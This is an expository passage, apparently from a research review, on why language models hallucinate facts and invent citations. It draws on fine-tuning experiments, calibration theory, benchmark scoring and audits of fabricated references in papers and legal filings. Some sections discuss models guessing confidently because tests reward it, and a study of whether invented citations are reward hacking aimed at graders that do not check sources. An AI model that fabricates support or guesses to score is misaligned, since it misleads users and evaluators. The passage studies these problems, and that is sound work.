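Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, varied one attribute at a time. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, lists the birth year, death year, major and university of 3,000 people. They taught 2,000 of these people to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. In four other versions of the fine-tuning, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

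| Attribute with unseen people | Accuracy on that attribute, all training people known | Accuracy on that attribute, unseen people used | Accuracy on real facts (19.9% with all training people known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half in three of the four cases and by almost exactly half in the fourth, even though the model had already been trained on the people in the test questions. Accuracy on the other three attributes hardly changed.

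A small share of unseen people did little damage if the training data also included questions about known people for the same attribute, but a lot of damage if it did not. Dang and colleagues conclude that having only unfamiliar people in one category of question matters more than the overall share of new facts. However, removing the known people also left fewer examples of that kind of question, which may explain some of the difference.

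These facts were probably still in the model. The researchers fine-tuned it on unseen people and finished with questions about known people, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy then returned almost to normal. Those questions did not cover the people in the test, so they could not have retaught the model those people's attributes. Many of the errors were therefore errors despite knowledge, caused by the new facts interfering with recall.

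### Why similar names interfere

Fine-tuning on unknown facts might cause the damage by teaching a model to answer whether or not it knows, by filling up its limited storage, or by disturbing stored facts about similar things. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

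The model perfectly learned both the new facts with realistic names and those with codes. After it learned a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had known was 39 percentage points below its peak. A million facts with codes lowered it by at most four points. If the problem were lack of space or a general habit of answering, the codes should have caused a similar drop.

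In another test with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's hidden states for the new names resembled those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
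| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each name has a list of numbers, *k*, that serves as its key, and training links the key to an answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old name by approximately:

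change = η × *A* × (*k*<sub>new</sub> · *k*<sub>old</sub>)

Here η is the size of the training step, *A* depends on the answers involved, and the last term measures the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys overlap. If this happens often enough, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan. The equation predicts which names will do more damage, but not how much damage they will do.

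The experiment does not rule out that fine-tuning teaches the model a habit of guessing, because it measured accuracy only on facts the model had known. Guessing would show up mainly in answers to questions about things the model had never known.

Researchers disagree about which part of the model is damaged. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and attributed the damage to changes in the MLPs. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained only the MLPs, recall of old facts fell as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, the model kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. Dang and colleagues, however, found that attention to people's names weakened as the model's accuracy fell, and that limiting changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. Both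 findings may be right, since attention depends on the hidden states that the MLPs help to produce, but neither study tested this.

### Two biographies of the same person

A model's training data can also contain two incompatible facts about someone. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models with 1.2 to 4 billion weights on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other.

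The models learned both versions. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 43% and 41%, and the other models split theirs about as evenly. Pham and colleagues then worded each prompt in five ways. GPT-2 XL gave both answers at least once each for 49% of the people, and the other models did so for 65–69%.

If the second biography is false, "Ohfgrgr" is a false claim about Cavalli. Most tests would count it as an error made despite knowledge, because another wording produces the right answer. But recall has not failed in the usual sense, since the model has accurately reproduced its training text. The error is in that text, and the model has no information about Cavalli that shows which version is true. Style may affect which version it gives. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and others, who found that models favour formal text with fewer spelling mistakes.

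To see where in the model the conflict arises, the researchers compared each model with a copy trained on only one biography per person. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the two were about equally certain until layer 40, after which the copy became more certain and the model with conflicting facts became less certain. Strengthening the 30 attention heads that most favoured one answer made the models switch to it in 84–99% of cases.

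### From invented people to real ones

When Pham and colleagues repeated this last test with real entities and events, the models switched in only 48–78% of cases. The models had already read about these subjects in many other texts, so fewer attention heads supported just one of the answers.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts for their 2024 study, but worried that a model might treat them differently from real ones. The comparison of Bergadena with random codes justifies their worry, because the choice of fake names can determine whether researchers find severe damage or almost none.

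Real facts also follow patterns. A surname can suggest where someone was born, so a model may guess correctly about a person it has never read about, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it is for Clara. Real people also vary enormously in how often they appear in text. Zucchet and colleagues tested a milder variation by making 8,000 of 128,000 people appear eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the frequent people and correctly answered about half of the questions about the others. Fine-tuning on the rarer people raised that share to nearly 70%, without the sudden losses that fine-tuning on new people causes, so even slight earlier exposure seems to matter.

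Storage capacity is rarely a constraint in these experiments. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. By that estimate, Zucchet and colleagues' model had room for 88 million bits, while the attributes of all 64,000 people amount to fewer than 4 million. A model with 7 billion weights would have room for the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. If so, larger models are limited less by capacity than by how often and in how many forms a fact appears in the training text.

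Among the effects seen with invented data, the damage from training on new facts has the best support from other data. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts and checked their main results on models with up to 32 billion weights. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other studies that found more hallucination in long-form writing too. None of these experiments used a model close to the leading ones of late 2026.

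Zucchet and colleagues' model differed from a chatbot mainly in having no way to decline to answer. It completed sentences that always ended in an attribute, and its training text never described a person as unknown. Claude 3.5 Haiku was in a similar position when it invented a sport for Michael Batkin outside any conversation. Confident answers about unfamiliar people can therefore result from learning to predict text alone. Whether a chatbot gives such answers also depends on what its later training rewards.

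## Why training rewards a plausible guess

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) estimated how many false statements to expect from a model after pre-training alone. Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to questions and to replies such as "I don't know", and proposed a reason why later training leaves many of these errors in place.

Both papers focus on arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A model can learn spelling and arithmetic from examples because they follow rules, but reading about a million other people's birthdays would not reveal a stranger's.

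The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training source, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

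error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misclassification rate is how often the model fails the Is-It-Valid task. |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training source.

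Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. There are 365 possible dates, of which 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and so labels every date an error. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the right one, for a misclassification rate of 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero:

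error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The actual error rate of a model that picks a date at random is also 99.7%, since it is wrong 364 times in 365. If the model instead knows 80% of the birthdays it is asked for and nothing about the other 20%, its misclassification rate is 10%. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is just under 20%.

A model with gaps in its knowledge has to be miscalibrated to avoid errors, but miscalibration alone does not prevent them. Suppose the model answers "1 January" for everyone whose birthday it does not know. It is then badly miscalibrated, with δ at about 20%, and the inequality no longer implies any errors, but the model is wrong about nearly all of these people. If it says "I don't know" instead, δ is again about 20% (assuming the training text always gives a date), but the model makes no errors.

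Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If the model's probabilities for the statements above the threshold were too high or too low overall, multiplying them all by the same number would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that correction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

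### Facts that appear only once

The 20% in this example was an assumption. Nobody can list all the facts missing from a real model's training text, but we can estimate their share with a method based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of examples.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that no other statement gave that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the text. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to such statements. Nearly all the possible ones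 are false, so about 20% of the birthdays the model produces should be false.

The singletons themselves need not be the errors, since the model may have memorised them. They serve to estimate how much is missing altogether.

The full theorem subtracts some small corrections. With at least 99% probability, for *N* training examples:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

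For a calibrated model and 100 million examples, this gives a minimum error rate of 18.0%. For one million examples the minimum is 7.7%, so the bound is informative only for large collections. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no general bound could be much higher.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using facts about films and very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50%. This increase was smaller than the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the theorem also subtracts miscalibration, which rose too.

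They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40%. Repetition makes the model more likely to produce familiar facts but doesn't supply missing ones. This helps when the prompt leaves the content open, but may help less when a user asks about a particular person who is unfamiliar to the model.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

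Developers could use later training to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for abstaining.

Penalties change the best policy. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then:

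expected score = *q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A test should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
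|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer that contains some false details.

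Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how much the scoring rule can matter. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Even a penalty of 0.05 points would reverse the ranking. Both models would have scored higher under the one-point penalty by declining every question, although they might have answered fewer if the instructions had mentioned the penalty.

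Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalise errors accordingly. They doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Giving models access to a search engine would not remove this incentive, because the benchmarks would still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

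The arithmetic shows which policy earns the most points, but not how much benchmark scores influence real training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct way that training rewards guessing. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their judgments passes this preference on to the model. According to the paper, gaps in knowledge and data make some errors unavoidable, and the incentives add more.

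### Wrong dates and invented titles

The inequality divides statements into valid ones and errors, regardless of whether an error describes something real. The wrong birthdays and invented dissertation titles that models gave for Kalai count equally as errors about arbitrary facts. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect fabricated entities and false claims about real ones to have different causes.

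References are a partial exception. Kalai and Vempala note that even an uncited paper's title usually appears several times in training text, because its authors list it on their websites and indexes copy it. If few real titles are missing from the training text, calibration does not force a model to invent any. They suggest that models may invent references because of limited storage capacity, but the experiments with invented people suggest that too little repetition and variety in the training text is a likelier cause.

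The theorem about arbitrary facts also assumes that every question has a correct answer. A question about a conference that never took place has none, so the singleton rate does not predict how often a model will describe the conference. The scoring argument may still apply, because a test with only answerable questions never rewards a model for rejecting the premise.

Neither half of the theory explains very well why a model makes errors despite knowing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B could name Greenland's national animal, so its switch to "Arctic fox" did not come from a missing fact. The scoring rule doesn't explain the switch either, because a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. The category that Kalai and colleagues call "poor models" comes closest to explaining these errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled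 the word out and correctly counted one. The inequality applies to such errors, but it cannot predict which stored facts a model will fail to recall.

### Are the errors inevitable?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) blame the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and reject the explanation from incentives. They argue that a transformer must always continue the text and has no representation of its own knowledge, so it fills gaps with plausible fiction whatever the scoring rule. As evidence, they report that a "Licensing Oracle" prevented all false answers in their experiments. This external program checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails.

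Part of this objection is mistaken. A transformer has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pre-training alone. The familiarity signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 also count against the claim that transformers represent nothing about their own knowledge. The oracle shows that outside checking can prevent false answers, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

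Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they doubt that a model can always identify when to abstain. Better scoring helps only if something inside the model differs between doubtful and reliable answers. Cheang and colleagues found little such difference for associated errors, which are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone does not prevent this. The model that gives "1 January" as every stranger's birthday is a simple example of an uncalibrated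 model that still hallucinates.

Their proof does not rule out abstention, because the original framework does not include questions or the answer "I don't know". The framework also defines truth oddly, counting as a fact any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If that source is Wikipedia, a model that correctly worked out something absent from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating. The definition works much better for birthdays than for conclusions reached by reasoning.

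### Rewarding the look of support

A grader who doesn't check sources may reward an answer for citing some. A model could then score higher by inventing references. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at the real goal. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the predictions and methods before querying any model.

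The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine, divided equally into three groups. The "known-real" questions called for well-known works, and the "obscure-but-real" ones for works cited only 2 to 49 times. The "unanswerable" questions had no correct reference, which Naboulsi checked by searching several databases for similar titles.

A model is unlikely to retrieve the right reference for an obscure work, and cannot do so for a work that does not exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if failed retrieval were the whole explanation, models should fabricate references at similar rates in both cases. A learned habit of making answers look supported should make the rates differ, because an honest answer can cite a reference only when the work exists. Naboulsi predicted that training after the base stage would increase fabrication most for obscure works.

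Twelve versions of open models, from three families, answered every question. Each family included a base model, a version trained on example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. However, the rise was not significantly steeper than for well-known works. When Naboulsi added three more models, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known works.

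This result counts against the prediction, but less clearly against the wider idea, because a model rewarded for citing sources in every answer might invent them for all kinds of question. The timing is more informative. Most of the increase was already present after training on example answers, when the model learns by imitation and nobody scores its own output. Preference-based rewards therefore cannot be the main cause in these models, although the people who chose the examples may have favoured answers with citations.

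Changing the prompt had the clearest effect:

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Base models | Models with later training |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question plus a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Longer answers explain only part of the increase. The rate was about 45% when the prompt asked the trained models for a long answer but did not mention sources. The share of all answers containing any citation fell from 68% to 32% when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

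The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates are not evidence of honesty. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models added later, did cite often, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for sources. The exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi used a language model to judge doubtful citations, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the citations classified as fabricated were real. A correction to the checking procedure raised the trained models' rate from 57% to 74% when the prompt asked for citations.

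Naboulsi also built a simple grader that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It rated the final release higher than the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. A grader that counted sources without checking them would therefore give higher scores to models that fabricate more.

Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, so they supply citations on request even when they have none. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with rewards that differ in whether they check that each source exists.

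## References assembled from real parts

A bibliographic reference combines several facts: a title, a list of authors, a journal or conference, a year and often an identifier. A language model can get some of these right and others wrong. A reference with only the year wrong is a false claim about a real paper, while one in which no detail matches any publication describes a fabricated paper. Many false references fall between these cases. A chimeric fabrication is a fabricated entity assembled from real parts, such as a reference that combines a real author and a real journal with a title that belongs to no paper.

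Errors in references are the best-measured kind of factual error because a program can check thousands of references against public indexes, which list most published papers.

### Which parts are real

When a language model cites a journal article that does not exist, the journal it names is usually real. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched for all 636 works they cited. Only 2% of the citations to nonexistent journal articles named a journal that did not exist.

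The authors are often real too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of references in computing education research, found a reference crediting a paper to four prominent scholars in that field who had not written it, or any other paper together that year. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), a much larger audit, found that non-existent references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent.

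The most detailed classification of such references is *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which gives each of 100 references a main category. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, had found them in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work | 66% |
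| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and invented parts | 27% |
| Identifier hijacking | A valid identifier that leads to a different paper | 4% |
| Placeholder hallucination | An unfinished template, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2% |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that belongs to no paper | 1% |

Ansari concludes that models mostly invent references instead of altering real ones, but the examples don't fully support this. A total fabrication is defined as having an invented journal or conference as well, but one example names *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, a real journal, and two others name real conferences. These references are chimeric, so the 66% probably understates how often real parts appear.

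Ansari also gave every reference a second category, which was identifier hijacking for 29 of them. Including the four in the table, about a third of the references had an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. Ansari classified all the references alone and acknowledges that the boundary between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous.

### How often models invent or misdescribe papers

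In Walters and Wilder's study, 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, usually a wrong year, volume or page number.

Those models are now old. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full. In 50 of the passages, the original reference was a fabrication the researchers had found in an earlier audit. The models could not search the web.

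A program searched four indexes for each title and flagged any real title with a similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. The researchers then checked every possible match by hand. They did not check whether the paper supported the passage, so any real paper counted. An identifier could be a PubMed number, from the main index of medical research, or a DOI, a permanent code for a publication.

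| Category | Definition | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title is real and at least one identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real but no identifier leads to the paper | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No index contains the title | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. This is more useful than the overall rate, which depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, but it still excludes the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

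Models often cited a real paper but got its authors wrong. Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, models had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. One wrong coauthor made the whole list count as wrong, although a model could stop early and write "et al." without penalty. Only 14.9% of all responses were right in every field, compared with 31.8% of those from models released in 2026.

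| Model | Verifiable references | Author list right, among verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

The first two models found real papers equally often, but one was far better at naming who wrote them. A test that counted only fabricated references would have missed this difference. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found the same gap with questions about orthopaedic guidelines, where only 7.13% of 2,736 references were fabricated but fewer than half were entirely correct.

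Claude Opus 4.8's fabrication rate was low partly because the model declined 52.1% of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining kept many false references out of the results, but Opus 4.8 still gave too many for its references to be trusted.

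### One reference under five rules

A reference that Ansari found in a NeurIPS paper shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has invented a paper or misdescribed a real one.

| Part | Reference in the NeurIPS paper | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" | The same |
| Authors | Sprague, Ye, Richardson and Durrett | Sprague, Ye, Durrett and two others, but not Richardson |
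| Conference | EMNLP | ICLR |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 |

Ansari includes this reference among 100 "hallucinated citations", under partial attribute corruption, while noting that the paper exists. Topaz and colleagues match references by title, so they would count the paper as real. Without an identifier that leads to the paper, the reference would be a partial match. Walters and Wilder count a work as real if its title and authors nearly match. Three of the four names are right, so Walters and Wilder would probably treat it as a real paper with errors, but this is a matter of judgement.

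Automated checks often combine several fields into one score. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use this formula:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* is the overlap between the authors' surnames, *y* is 1 if the year is right and 0.5 if it is one year off, and *v* is the similarity of the journal or conference names. A reference counts as existing if *s* is at least 0.85, as fabricated if *s* is below 0.60, and as "unresolved" if *s* is in between.

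For the MuSR reference, *t* is 1 and *y* is 0.5. If *a* is the share of the listed surnames that are right, it is 0.75, and the two conference names have so little in common that *v* is close to zero:

*s* ≈ 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0 = 0.825

The reference is therefore unresolved. If the index listed the paper under 2023, as it might for an early version posted online, the score would be 0.90 and the reference would count as existing.

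*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) scores a reference on its title (60 points), authors (20) and year (20). If a year that is off by one earns no points, the MuSR reference scores 75. Naser calls scores from 65 to 79 "probable" matches, but the main results require at least 80 for a match, so they would count this reference as hallucinated.

Near-copies of real titles cause a similar problem. Suppose a model shortened the title to "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with reasoning". The similarity measure that Topaz and colleagues use divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both titles. The real title has 73 characters and the short one has 58, all of which match:

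2 × 58 / (73 + 58) ≈ 0.89

This reference counts as a real paper with a slightly wrong title at a cut-off of 0.85, but as a fabrication at their cut-off of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues' measure of title similarity ignores missing words, so it would give the short title the maximum score. A higher cut-off would still require judgement. Changing "soft" to "hard" in the original title gives a similarity of about 0.95, although a paper with that title would presumably be about something else. Topaz and colleagues checked possible matches by hand to exclude cases like this.

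These choices can greatly change the headline figures. When Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet for references without special restrictions, 38.1% existed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. They also checked 100 references from the whole study by hand, including 35 unresolved ones. Of those 35, they judged 16 fabricated and four real, and could not settle the other 15. If the same proportions apply to Claude Sonnet's unresolved references, its fabrication rate is about 37%. Counting every unresolved reference as fabricated raises the rate to 62%.

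The rules for counting a cited work as real also affect how many errors researchers find in references to real papers. Walters and Wilder found wrong author lists for 14% of the real works that GPT-3.5 cited and 6% of those that GPT-4 cited. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports 14.9% for GPT-4o. Topaz and colleagues found errors in nearly half of the author lists they checked. Different models and subjects may explain part of the gap, but Walters and Wilder counted a work as real only if its listed authors nearly matched the true ones. They would have counted a real title with mostly invented authors as a fabricated work, while Topaz and colleagues would have counted it as a real work with the wrong authors.

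Matching by title first seems the best rule for most purposes, because a title usually identifies a paper and is what a reader would search for. By this rule, the MuSR reference misdescribes a real paper. The rule works less well for another of Ansari's examples, which lists nine power engineers who wrote a paper together in 2020 but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers. No paper has that title, but a reader who searched for the nine names would find the paper the reference probably came from. Reporting each field separately, as Topaz and colleagues do, is more informative than relying on a single fabrication rate.

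### Invented court cases

Court filings contain the same mixture of errors. Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools.

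Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, distinguishes cases that do not exist from false quotations of real cases and misrepresentations of what real cases decided. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline, lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that drew on ChatGPT. The database lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in that brief. A filing in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* contained 13 fake citations and attributed invented quotations to eight real cases, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

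In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a student's analysis of the database, Burton counted 342 American cases up to October 2025. Invented cases or citations appeared in 91% of them, and nearly 10% had all three kinds of error. These figures cover the errors that courts noticed, and a non-existent case is easier to notice than a subtly misrepresented one.

Some invented cases are assembled from parts of real ones. One in *Mata* was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that "Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings" is a real, unrelated case. American citations also include a number that shows where to find the decision, and the name and number may belong to different cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a filing that cited "Tinch v. Video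 Industrial Services" with a number that belongs to "Dolberry v. Jakob". The name and the number could each identify a real case, so either could be the error.

They count such mismatches as hallucinations, along with citations that match no case at all. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. These figures exclude false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases.

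### What the parts suggest about the cause

A model seems to produce a recombined reference by filling in each part with something that fits the parts before it. Journal names and well-known scholars appear very often in training text, but a particular title may appear with its full list of authors only a few times. The model could therefore produce real parts without having stored which of them belong together.

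References that list the correct first author followed by invented coauthors fit this account. Researchers often cite a paper by its first author and "et al.", so a model may have read the first author's name beside the title many times and the other names only rarely. Topaz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Other results suggest that models invent references mainly where their knowledge is thin. All ten models Naser tested fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. When Zhao and colleagues limited Claude Sonnet to recent years, the share of its references that existed fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. The model almost always gave a year within the limit, so it followed the instruction but produced few real papers. Models also invent fewer references on familiar subjects. Naser cites research in which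 GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% on less well-known disorders.

Larger models also name more real papers. Topaz and colleagues could verify 2.2% of the references from Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% of those from the larger Llama 4 Maverick. They caution that their comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training.

None of this proves that a particular false reference came from ignorance. A model that had stored MuSR's five authors but failed to recall two of them could produce the same list as a model that had never stored those two. The nine power engineers are stronger evidence of stored knowledge, because nine real coauthors are unlikely to appear together by chance. But the model may have stored the names without the title, or stored both and failed to recall the title. A real title with the wrong author can also result from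 false familiarity, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy.

Working identifiers are weaker evidence than they seem. PubMed numbers its records roughly in order, so an invented number in the usual range will often lead to some real paper. One model in Topaz and colleagues' test gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. It could have done this without storing anything about orthodontics. Ansari's description of such references as a "strategy" that exploits readers' habits goes further than the evidence, because a model guessing digits would also produce them.

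A model may also repeat a false reference from its training text. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an early version of another paper, which contained exactly the same false citation until its authors corrected it. Ansari thinks a model learned the citation in training, but the NeurIPS authors could have copied it themselves. People handled the published references before they appeared, and nobody knows which model, if any, produced most of them.

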